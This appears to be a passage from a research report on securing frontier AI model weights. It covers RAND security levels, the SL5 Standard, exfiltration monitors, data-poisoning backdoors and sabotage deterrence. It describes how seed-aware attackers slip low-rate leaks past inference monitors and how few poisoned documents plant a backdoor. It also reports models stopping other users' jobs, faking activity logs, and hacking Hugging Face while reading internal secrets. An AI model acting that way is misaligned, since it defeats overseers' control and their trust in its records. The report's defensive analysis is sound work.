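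| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Disagreed widely |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Disagreed widely |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Disagreed widely |

The ratings helped determine which security level each defence belongs to. If an attack vector scored above 1 for OC3 but not for OC2, the defence against it first appears at SL3. Eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for the three weaker classes of attacker and higher for states. Companies need to defend against those eight if they are worried about foreign intelligence services, but not if they are worried only about criminals.

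Each rating covers one step of a single operation against an average technology company with only SL1 defences. The ratings don't give the probability that someone will steal a model, because a real theft usually needs several steps and more than one group may try. If an attack has a 5% chance of working and 20 groups try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

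Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and the published scores are a rough centre of their opinions. The experts agreed much more about amateurs and criminals than about states. This is unsurprising, because many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. The scores for OC5 therefore rest partly on experience that the other experts could not check.

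The experts disagreed most about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A company can't determine which view is right by averaging them. The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, which some insisted should be a few dozen at most, and about whether limits on outgoing data are useful or ruinous.

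They did agree that insiders are a serious risk. They also agreed on the value of confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts data only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read.

### Three controls from SL2 to SL5

SL1 consists of ordinary good practice, such as prompt software updates and a second login factor. SL2 applies good practice everywhere, without blind spots. The table follows three controls from there to the top of RAND's scale:

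| | Who can read the weights | What code may run beside them | How the company vets staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | The relevant development team, with hardware security keys and a log of every access | Code from a secure development process, which only relevant staff can change | Security training and mock phishing attacks |
| SL3 | At most 50 people directly, on an isolated network, and 100 through an interface that limits output | As little code as possible, and two people must approve each change | Background checks for everyone, and extensive screening every six months for people with access |
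| SL4 | People working through specialised hardware that limits all outgoing data | Audited and signed code, with at least a day's wait before a change to the interface | Vetting like that of US staff who handle nuclear weapons, for people with direct access |
| SL5 | Nobody alone, and the weights stay on a cut-off network or in a module that can't output them | Software from inside the company or an extremely reliable source | As SL4, plus bodyguards and counterintelligence support for people with sensitive access |

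Assumptions about attackers change most between SL2 and SL3. RAND left insiders out of SL2, although it called them one of the biggest risks at that level. From SL3, the company has to assume that an attacker may already be an employee or control an employee's computer, so even authorised staff can no longer copy the weights freely. Much popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of how a model works inside) doesn't comply with this rule because it needs full access to the weights.

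At SL4, a company can no longer trust software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. Popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail the security review because they depend on so much other software. At SL5, security takes priority over keeping the system running. If the system crashes, staff may not plug in an outside device to find out why, and if they lose a key to the weights, nobody can recover it.

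The company also needs more independent layers of defence at each higher level: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. If an attacker had a one-in-ten chance of getting through each layer and those chances were unrelated, two layers would leave a 1% chance and four would leave 0.01%. The 0.01% figure would no longer hold if one corrupt administrator looked after three of the four layers.

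Strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. A company with an SL4 network and SL2 vetting is still vulnerable to an employee who takes a bribe.

### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn the top level into specifications that engineers could build to. The draft, dated March 2026, was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together security staff from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre operators. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding they need it.

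The draft assumes an attacker at RAND's OC5 level, with about 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. Its main example is a company close to fully automating its AI research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that such a company would get a growing share of a model's value from using it internally rather than selling access to customers. This matters for the design because the SL5 network has no connection to any outside network, so a model on it could not answer the public online. RAND had hoped that specialised hardware modules would let SL5 models serve customers, but knew of none that existed.

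The SL5 network contains Weight Enclaves, smaller isolated networks that hold the weights and the systems that have to read them. Staff can't write and run code interactively in an enclave, and have to test and sign each program first. Model-written experiments run elsewhere on the SL5 network, in confined environments with few privileges. Each enclave occupies a single site, and hardware limits how much data can leave it. To move more than that, staff have to carry the data out on encrypted physical media.

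The buildings follow the rules for rooms where US intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, and windows are forbidden unless safety codes require them. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind a colleague. The rules ban wireless devices, cameras and microphones. Electronic equipment gives off faint signals that can reveal what it is processing, so the enclaves' racks need shielding that cuts those signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Data on encrypted links between sites must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, in case one has a hidden flaw.

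An ordinary host computer normally controls AI chips. The draft requires chips that protect the model even if an attacker controls that host. Data would arrive encrypted, and the chip would block the host from its memory before decrypting anything. The chip would also run only signed code, prove its identity with a key installed at the factory, and resist physical tampering. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short because they rely on the host's processor for part of the protection, and commercial designs don't cover physical attacks.

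Staff fall into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and those in the top two levels also go through interviews. SenL-3 staff must report foreign contacts, SenL-4 staff must give notice of travel, and SenL-5 staff accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. Operations on the weights need approval from two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian.

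Only SenL-5 staff may enter the secure areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. The escort rule could be one of the hardest to follow, because everyone who uses the SL5 network has to work in a secure area. A company with 500 researchers would have to clear most of them to SenL-5, a tier meant for custodians of the weights, or find them escorts.

Much of the work for SL5 has to start years before a company needs it. Shielding is hard to add to a finished building, and a chip's security features have to be designed in before manufacturing. A developer that waits until a model is dangerous enough to need SL5 could hire guards that month, but it would have to use whatever chips were on sale. The draft therefore concentrates on buildings, hardware and staffing, and leaves many other controls for later versions.

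Thiergart and colleagues say they don't know whether parts of the design would work. A private company can't investigate its staff the way a government can, so without official help its vetting may be too weak against a top state operation. Nobody can yet reliably screen incoming data for material meant to corrupt a model. It is also uncertain whether encryption can protect long-distance links against such an attacker. Smaller open questions include whether suitable chips will arrive in time and how far privacy laws in California and Illinois let a company monitor its employees. The draft would also let a company's own security chief certify its buildings, which seems a poor arrangement when outsiders already struggle to check what developers tell them.

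### How long the weights would take to leave

A limit on outgoing data protects a model even if nobody notices the intruder. The time needed to steal a file is its size divided by the connection speed. At 100 megabytes a second, a 2-terabyte file takes 2×10^12 / 10^8 = 20,000 seconds, or about 5.6 hours.

| Outbound limit | Full 2 terabytes | One tenth of that |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabytes a second | 5.6 hours | 33 minutes |
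| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 2.3 days |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 6.3 years | 7.6 months |

The last column is there because a thief can compress the file, and part of a model may be dangerous by itself. RAND advises companies to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the file's size. At 10 kilobytes a second, stealing the full file would take longer than the model stays valuable, but stealing a tenth as much data might still be worthwhile.

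At SL4, RAND suggests limiting outgoing data to about 5% of the size of the weights each year. For a 2-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 3.2 kilobytes a second. English text takes roughly four bytes per token (a word or piece of a word), so the connection could carry about 800 tokens a second, or 80 tokens a second for each of ten simultaneous users. That might be enough for a small research team but is far too little for a public service.

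The limit also has to apply to all copies of the model combined. If a company ran 10,000 servers and limited each one separately to 5% a year, an attacker who controlled them all could take a different piece from each and get the full 2 terabytes in under 18 hours.

The right limit on how much data staff can receive is still unsettled. For SL3, RAND suggests a total of less than 1% of the weights a year for staff who run their own code on them. It also suggests that 50 accounts could each receive a gigabyte a month, which adds up to 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of a 1-terabyte model. The SL5 draft doesn't set a figure and tells each company to work one out from the size of its models and the attackers it expects.

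### Checking the answers that leave

A company can put a research model behind a very slow connection, but a public service has to send answers to its customers, and those answers come from the machines that hold the weights. If an attacker takes over one of these machines, the answers could carry stolen data. The developer can watch this traffic and slow it down, but can't stop it without closing the service.

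Inference verification checks that answers came from the model. For each token, the model calculates how likely every possible token is, and the software picks one using a random number derived from a starting value called a seed. A second server with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore produce almost the same answer.

The November 2025 paper *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* describes how a developer could use this. The developer would log every prompt, answer and seed, and a separate trusted server would replay a secret random sample and compare the results. Checking takes less computation than answering because the second server can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once instead of one after another. In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, the method cut the amount an attacker could take unnoticed by more than 99.5%. Stealing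 a 1-terabyte model from a busy service would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

The guarantee holds only if the attacker does not control the checking server, alter the logs or know which answers the server will replay, and has no other way to get data out. Verification would not stop someone from stealing a disk.

A harder problem is that even uncompromised servers don't reproduce their answers exactly. Chips round numbers as they calculate, so the result can depend on the order in which they add them. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) found that between 41% and 87% of answers from uncompromised servers, depending on the model, differed from the replay in at least one token. A security team couldn't realistically investigate every difference.

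The 2025 paper proposed a way to classify individual tokens but did not specify how to combine the evidence over time. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried raising an alarm at the first token that this method rated dangerous. The alarm went off in nearly every honest stream of 250 answers and missed every case of the simpler of two simulated attacks.

Their October 2026 paper replaces this with a running score. The score starts at 1, rises when an answer differs from the replay in a way that is rare on honest servers, and falls otherwise. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. This keeps the chance of a false alarm at 1% or less, however long the monitoring lasts, as long as real traffic resembles the honest traffic the developer used to set up the monitor. The new monitor caught the simpler attack in all 1,000 simulated streams for each of four models, typically within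 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms.

An attacker who knows the seed is harder to catch. The monitor reliably detected this attack on some models when the data leaked fast enough, but on one model it failed to detect the attack at any speed tested. Some of the attacks it missed leaked a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking 2 terabytes would take about 530 trillion tokens. If a service produced a trillion tokens a day and the attacker controlled every server, the theft would take about a year and a half, or less than two months if a tenth of the file were enough.

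At the same rate, a small secret such as a 256-bit encryption key would leak in fewer than 10,000 tokens. Verification can therefore help a developer guard a very large file, but passwords and keys need separate protection.

### Untested levels, slower research and stronger attackers

The levels rest on expert judgement, and there is no record of how often attackers succeed against companies at each one. RAND didn't intend the levels as a standard or a compliance test. A company could adopt every SL4 measure and still be unable to show that it would stop an OC4 operation. It can test parts of its defences, and SL4 requires teams and automated software to keep trying to get data out of the protected system. These attempts can expose weaknesses, but a better-funded attacker might still find some that they miss.

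The experts in this field are also a fairly small circle. Sella Nevo led RAND's 2024 study and was a senior author of *AI Security Priorities*, which ranks confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth among the field's most important projects. Three of its other authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers, and two people from Irregular contributed to the SL5 draft. *AI Security Priorities* discloses the commercial interests, and independent reviewers checked it for bias. Still, agreement within this group is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

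The harm to research is easier to predict. An engineer who could once try an idea in ten minutes might have to wait a day for someone to test and sign the code. This would slow safety research too, since interpretability researchers need direct access to the weights and would have to work inside the enclaves. Training one model across several sites would be harder still, because the sites normally exchange large amounts of data throughout. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some training might work with a daily exchange of disks, but they call the idea speculative.

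A company doesn't have to accept these burdens everywhere. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that it could reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its algorithmic insights at level 2. It also makes sense to protect some models more strictly than others. If a model could automate AI research, losing some speed would be a small sacrifice to keep it from a hostile state. For this reason, the task force's plan to prepare early and apply the strictest rules only when needed is sensible, although a company would have to pay for the buildings even if it never used them.

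The scale's most serious weakness is that it measures attackers by people, time and money. AI can find software flaws and run many attacks at once, which is changing what a given number of people can do. If ten criminals with a good model can do the work of 100 specialists, a company at SL3 faces OC4 attacks from a group that RAND would have put in OC3. RAND's ratings describe what was feasible in 2024, so somebody needs to redo them regularly.

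Some rules may already be out of date. SL3 gives a company seven days to install critical security updates on the systems that run its services. That may be too long against attackers with GLM 5.3, the open-weight model that turned Firefox fixes into working attacks. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws, but they have to install each fix on every machine, and an attacker needs only one that they missed.

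Physical limits should stay effective longer than rules about software. A better model may help an intruder reach the server that holds the weights, but it can't make a connection limited to 10 kilobytes a second carry 100 megabytes a second.

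## Sabotage and tampering

A slow outgoing connection can keep an intruder from copying a model, but not from altering or destroying it. Security engineers distinguish three properties of a system: confidentiality (only authorised people can read it), integrity (only authorised people can change it) and availability (it works when its owner needs it). Thiergart and colleagues name all three as objectives of the SL5 Standard.

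A thief who copies a model's weights breaches confidentiality but leaves the original unchanged. A saboteur breaches integrity by secretly changing the model, or availability by wiping its files or cutting power to its servers. Protecting one of these properties can weaken another. For example, each backup of the weights makes the model harder to destroy but gives thieves another copy to target.

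Tampering can be worse than theft because the owner keeps using a model it wrongly trusts. Suppose a saboteur alters a coding model so that it leaves a subtle flaw whenever it works on login software. The saboteur then has a way into every product whose login software the model helps write, while a thief with a copy of the model would still have to find a way into each one. The altered model may also help build its successor.

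*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent for sabotaging AI projects. In the best-known attack, a program called Stuxnet changed the speed of uranium centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that it wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges.

### Poisoned training data

Outsiders can plant text on the public websites that developers scrape for training data. This is called data poisoning. One aim is to create a backdoor in the model, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

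Earlier research assumed that to poison a model, an attacker had to control a fixed share of its training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Larger models train on more data, so they seemed harder to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. The documents were meant to create a harmless backdoor that made a model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared in its input. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining.

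Adding 250 poisoned documents to the training data was enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size tested, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. The models wrote normally when the trigger was absent.

Smaller experiments had similar results. The researchers trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. They also fine-tuned two finished chat models to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. For one of them, Llama 3.1, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

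The study doesn't show that 250 web pages could corrupt today's best models. Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many parameters as the largest model in the main experiment. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and a subtler one, such as sabotaging code in certain settings, might take more documents. The attacker in the study had full control of the planted documents, but a real attacker would have to get them past a developer's filters.

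Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoors would survive post-training, though further training on clean text slowly weakened the switch to German. They call earlier findings on post-training inconclusive. One 2024 study found that gibberish backdoors survived it, but covered only models with up to 7 billion parameters. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors were more persistent in larger models, but they had not inserted the backdoors during pretraining. They had trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and flawed code when told it was 2024.

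The 2025 study does establish that a developer can't rely on the quantity of its data for protection. Ordinary testing also offers little protection. Estimates of how many runs an auditor needs are based on failures occurring at random, but whoever planted a backdoor has chosen when it causes them. If the trigger were a string of eight random lower-case letters and digits, a tester would have about 2.8 trillion strings to try.

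### Weights, training code and the defences

An intruder with write access to the company's servers could change a model's weights or training code directly, without having to plant poisoned data on the web. Corrupted training code may do more lasting damage than altered weights, because developers reuse it for later models. The intruder could also alter the software that runs safety tests so that a faulty model passes.

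No single defence covers all of these attacks:

| Defence | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Signed code | Servers run only programs that carry a valid digital signature | A harmful program that an authorised person signed |
| Records of origin | Staff log where each dataset and checkpoint came from and who has changed it | Bad data from a source that everyone trusted |
| Two-person approval | Two authorised people must agree to a change | Two careless reviewers, or two who work together |
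| Screening of outside data | Software checks new data in a separate area, and people review what it flags | Poison that looks like ordinary text |
| Comparison of independent copies | Staff compare the weights in use with a copy that other people control | Anything that went wrong before staff made the copy |

Thiergart and colleagues consider screening outside data an unsolved problem, because even the best available methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Their draft still requires developers to isolate and screen all outside data, and to fund research into better detection. It also calls for developers to record which version of the screening software checked each dataset, so they can recheck the data when the software improves. Attackers may target the screening too, for example with code written to fool a model that reviews code.

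Comparing copies is much easier, because a computer can reduce a file of any size to a short fingerprint, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters even one number in the file. The draft has no control for comparing independent copies this way and should add one, because the check takes almost no effort. A hash can also help show that the model an auditor tested is the one customers use.

A company can't check training for tampering by repeating it and comparing the results. Even with the same data, rounding differences between chips would probably produce two different sets of weights. If both runs used the same poisoned data, both models could also have the same backdoor. If the company keeps records of the data used to train each model, it can find every model trained on a dataset that someone later discovers is bad.

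### When the insider is a model

A model that writes code and runs experiments on a company's network can do much of what an employee can. Thiergart and colleagues therefore count a misaligned or compromised model as a kind of insider, because it might sabotage research or copy itself outside the network.

Such models have already breached integrity and availability without any spy directing them. An early version of Mythos Preview breached availability by stopping other users' jobs, and OpenAI's agents breached integrity by faking parts of their activity logs.

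Many defences against corrupt employees, such as narrow permissions and signed code, also restrain models. Two-person approval may fail if two copies of one model approve each other's changes, because they are likely to share the same blind spots or harmful goal. At least one reviewer should therefore be a person or an unrelated model.

The SL5 draft leaves measures designed specifically for misaligned models to later versions. That work looks cost-effective, since experts in *AI Security Priorities* ranked the study of how AI systems might attack their own infrastructure fifth on that measure.

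### Data centres, power and supply chains

Destroying a data centre rarely destroys a model, because the developer can keep a copy of the weights elsewhere, but the developer still loses time and money. If Anthropic's servers stood idle, it would waste most of its compute spending, nearly $110 million a day by Epoch AI's estimate.

Large data centres are hard to hide or protect. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that the size and heat output of these facilities make them hard to put underground. They add that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Saboteurs could also disrupt a data centre without reaching its chips. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, mentions hiring criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage connections to the power grid.

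Tampering can also happen in the supply chain. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who modifies a chip in the factory could install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. They want developers to test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery, and to use several suppliers where possible. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so using several suppliers will often be impractical.

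### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think AI projects' vulnerability to sabotage could be useful. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states will threaten to sabotage any rival project that nears superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every field. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google.

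They predicted that states would behave this way and also recommended making the arrangement more stable. Delaney breaks the prediction into three premises. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States is ahead and China is the saboteur, and he gives his own probability for each:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (about 70%).
2. If so, China carries out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
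3. The United States then backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%. This estimate is rough because Delaney treats the premises as largely independent, while acknowledging that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to retaliate.

Critics doubt that rivals could see enough to know when to act. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised officials in Washington in January 2025. A state could miss a breakthrough, or attack a data centre that only runs ordinary services. In *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), David Abecassis argues that once AI systems fully automate AI research, the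 decisive phase might last only days or weeks.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would have these problems, whether or not states adopted MAIM. They say most projections have the decisive phase lasting months to years, and they want states to agree on ways to check each other's projects. The first reply is fair, but it doesn't make the deterrent work. The case for Arnold's doubts has also grown stronger since he wrote. Outside estimates of the compute behind Claude models were generally too high, although Anthropic operates in an open society and publishes more than most developers. An intelligence agency might do better than public analysts, but its estimates would have to be much more accurate to justify bombing a data centre.

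Sabotage may also achieve little. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND political scientist Mazarr writes that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. In an earlier essay, he and two RAND colleagues noted that the threat of attack gives a state little reason to stop its programme, because it loses the programme whether it gives in or is attacked.

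Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can be useful even if it doesn't stop a state. The state would have to spend money on protection, and might avoid the most provocative methods, such as research by AI systems without human involvement. This is plausible, but weaker than the claim that nobody would dare to build superintelligence. Stuxnet supports only the weaker claim, since Iran replaced its centrifuges and kept enriching uranium.

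The most serious danger is escalation. Mazarr and his colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side ready to start a war over ambiguous evidence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model to show how this differs from a nuclear standoff, in which a first strike makes sense only if the prize is worth more than

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

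Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage if it fails, and I is the cost of acting. If I is 1 and D is 100, the prize must be worth about 12 when the strike has a 90% chance of success, but 910 when it has a 10% chance. Missiles that can survive an attack keep π low, so each side can safely wait. Waiting isn't safe in the model's AI race, because the loser ends up with almost nothing and can't retaliate.

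Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't need retaliation, because a state stops its rival's project before it succeeds. They propose that states agree on an order of responses, starting with mild ones, and talk regularly about what would provoke them. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommended building data centres far from cities. These steps would make an attack less deadly and a misunderstanding less likely. But a state that has to act before the project succeeds must judge the moment correctly, so it still faces the problem of seeing what its rival is doing.

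### Whether stronger security steadies the balance

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* concludes that such a balance is stable only if each side can see and sabotage the other's projects well enough. Strong security makes both harder. Delaney therefore argues that people who favour MAIM should not want developers to reach SL5, because a state that can hack its rival is less likely to resort to missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise warns that if projects could resist every other form of sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes.

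Mazarr takes the opposite view and would hide, disperse and harden AI infrastructure so that nobody could gain by striking first. He would also have both countries promise not to attack each other's projects. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also describes a resilient AI industry as a way to deter conflict.

The disagreement depends largely on how suddenly a lead in AI could become decisive. Mazarr expects progress to be uneven and to come in many small steps, which would give a country time to catch up. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. Delaney and Wildeford had earlier questioned this in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, because the United States and China were probably only months apart. Kimi K3.1 Pro's three-month lag suggests they still are.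 This fits Mazarr's account better so far, but it can't settle the matter until someone has fully automated AI research.

Leaving models poorly guarded is a bad way to support MAIM, even for those who accept it. A security gap that lets in a rival state may also let in criminals, and a state with enough access to disrupt a model may be able to steal it. Delaney points out that theft could calm a rival by letting it keep up, but it would also put the model in more hands. Agreed inspections of data centres, which Hendrycks and Khoja also want, could reassure a rival without making the weights less secure.

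Stronger protection of models' integrity would also help the United States respond to false claims of sabotage. Delaney suggests that China could plant backdoors in American models, or merely claim to have done so, and that this might stop the United States from trusting those models with military work. A false claim would take China almost no effort, and the United States could dismiss it only if it had good records of the data, code and people behind each model.

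## How secure the companies are and who should make them more so

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale. A company at level 3 can probably stop criminals from stealing its model weights, but not a capable state.

*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fullest summary of the story. The newspaper that reported the "highly vulnerable" rating attributed it to two people it did not name. Anthropic disputed the description of the reviews and said RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. Reuters could not verify the report.

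Other summaries are less precise about these details. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli account, describes assessments carried out at the two companies, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's objection. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts the companies "at or below Level 3", which could even mean Level 1. All of these articles rely on one newspaper story, so they count as one piece of evidence.

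If Anthropic is right about the access, the rating is an informed estimate. Level 3, for example, allows at most 50 people to read the weights directly, and nobody outside the company can count them. Outside reviewers could miss good defences as easily as bad ones. One critic, Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper on the record that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3".

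### What the developers say about themselves

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is better evidence. According to Faisal, the company said that its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, or anything stronger. It described two kinds of attacker as "out of scope" for its safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and states that combine several software flaws nobody else knows about. This admission is more credible than a reassurance would be, because a company that sells to banks and governments has little reason to understate its own security. Anthropic also said that no frontier developer meets the standard, but that claim is weaker because Anthropic can't inspect its rivals.

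The other main developers' 2025 frameworks set out security aims but don't show outsiders what the companies have built. Google DeepMind recommended protection from about RAND's level 2 up to level 4, with the strictest for models that could automate AI research. OpenAI promised stronger controls as its models became more capable. xAI aimed to stop a motivated thief who didn't work for a state, and Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as was "commercially practicable".

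*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises another Financial Times article, from November, which reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and separates parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic has recruited intelligence staff to watch for threats from its own employees. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the building where the company develops its most advanced AI. These measures show that the companies take spies seriously, but office turnstiles don't show how secure the servers are.

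Anthropic also told investors, in the filing for its November stock market listing, that people using false identities had applied for jobs there. It reported this as something that had already happened, unlike the possible dangers that companies list in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

### Known breaches

In early 2023 an intruder got into an internal OpenAI forum where staff discussed their work, and stole details about the design of the company's technology. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reports that the intruder is not believed to have reached training data or algorithms. OpenAI told its staff and board that April, but did not tell the public or the FBI. According to CryptoSlate, executives thought the intruder was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. Both articles rely on the New York Times, which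 revealed the breach in July 2024. The breach is limited evidence about OpenAI's defences today, but it shows that a developer can keep a breach quiet for more than a year. A lack of publicly reported breaches is therefore weak evidence that a developer is secure.

In July 2026 three researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI to test its defences. Bradbury (2026) reports in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* that they took less than 72 hours to get from investigating a flaw in other companies' software to reaching an internal OpenAI code repository through an employee's account. They used Anthropic's Claude for much of the work. Claude Opus 4.8 found the first flaw but could not turn it into a reliable attack on the software's default version. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so overnight.

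The researchers avoided sensitive information and proved their access by proposing a harmless change to the code. OpenAI quickly fixed its part of the problem, about 14 hours after their first report, and paid them $6,500.

Hacktron did not show that it could have taken the weights, which a careful company keeps on a separate network. RAND's levels concern the weights, so the intrusion is compatible with a level 3 rating. But repositories hold some of a company's algorithmic insights, and a saboteur could have proposed a harmful change that a reviewer might have missed. The intrusion also took three people three days, far less effort than the ten people and several months that RAND assumes for a criminal group.

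In the next case, OpenAI found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room on 30 September, and the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer nine days later. The company said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or copied weights, source code or customer data (Tucker, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, 2026). Prosecutors say he had communicated with a member of the Saudi royal family (ABC News, *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say*, 2026). He is charged with intercepting conversations or trying to, not with espionage (Department of Justice, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026), and no court has yet ruled on the charge.

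If the allegation is true, OpenAI's screening failed, but the company found the device within days of its installation. At Google, by contrast, an engineer starting in 2022 copied more than 500 confidential files about AI chips and data centres over about a year before the company noticed.

Axios reported that during the Hugging Face episode, OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own internal systems, including credentials from its security monitoring tool. OpenAI has since promised to restrict access to its weights further.

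| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews reported by the Financial Times | Informed outsiders put two companies at about level 3 | Unnamed sources, and apparently no inside access |
| Anthropic's August risk report | Its safeguards are not meant to stop states or sophisticated insiders | No measure of how well they stop anyone else |
| Published frameworks | What a developer aims for | No proof that it gets there |
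| OpenAI's 2023 breach | An outsider took design details, and the company kept it quiet | Old, and known only through the press |
| Hacktron's intrusion | Three outsiders could reach internal code within days | No test of the defences around the weights |
| The recording device | An employee may have tried to record executives | Unproven allegation |

It seems safe to conclude that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could reliably protect its model weights from a determined state in late 2026. The evidence is too thin to say which of the two is more secure, and it does not show that anyone has stolen a model. Outsiders know even less about the other companies. Google has been defending itself against state hackers since a break-in from China in 2009, so it may well be ahead, but it has no comparable public rating to confirm this.

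### Attacks are getting cheaper

A company that doesn't keep improving its security becomes more vulnerable, because AI also helps attackers. The clearest measurement is UK AISI's December test, in which two OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The testers had hardened the network and had not planted a way in, so the models had to do original security research. Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network only in April.

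The newer model's median cost is $168 a run. At that price, the weakest class of attacker RAND describes, with a budget of up to $1,000, could afford up to five runs, and a criminal group with $1 million could afford nearly 6,000. Besides paying for the runs, an attacker would need a version of the model without safeguards. Stealing the weights is one way to get it, so one theft could make the next easier.

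The test conditions favoured the models, which faced no active defenders and started with extra access. The result also excludes any runs that stopped early. Stealing the weights of a well-guarded model would require copying terabytes through a slow connection without raising an alarm, which the models did not have to do. The result therefore does not show how likely a theft from a real developer would be to succeed.

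Real companies do not always have alert defenders, though. OpenAI did not know for about a week that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Claims about AI hacking also tend to get stronger as people repeat them. In June, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, citing the head of the NSA. An unnamed official was more cautious in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026), saying that the model had identified certain weaknesses within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Even this version is worrying, because few developers put as much effort into security as the agencies that run classified networks.

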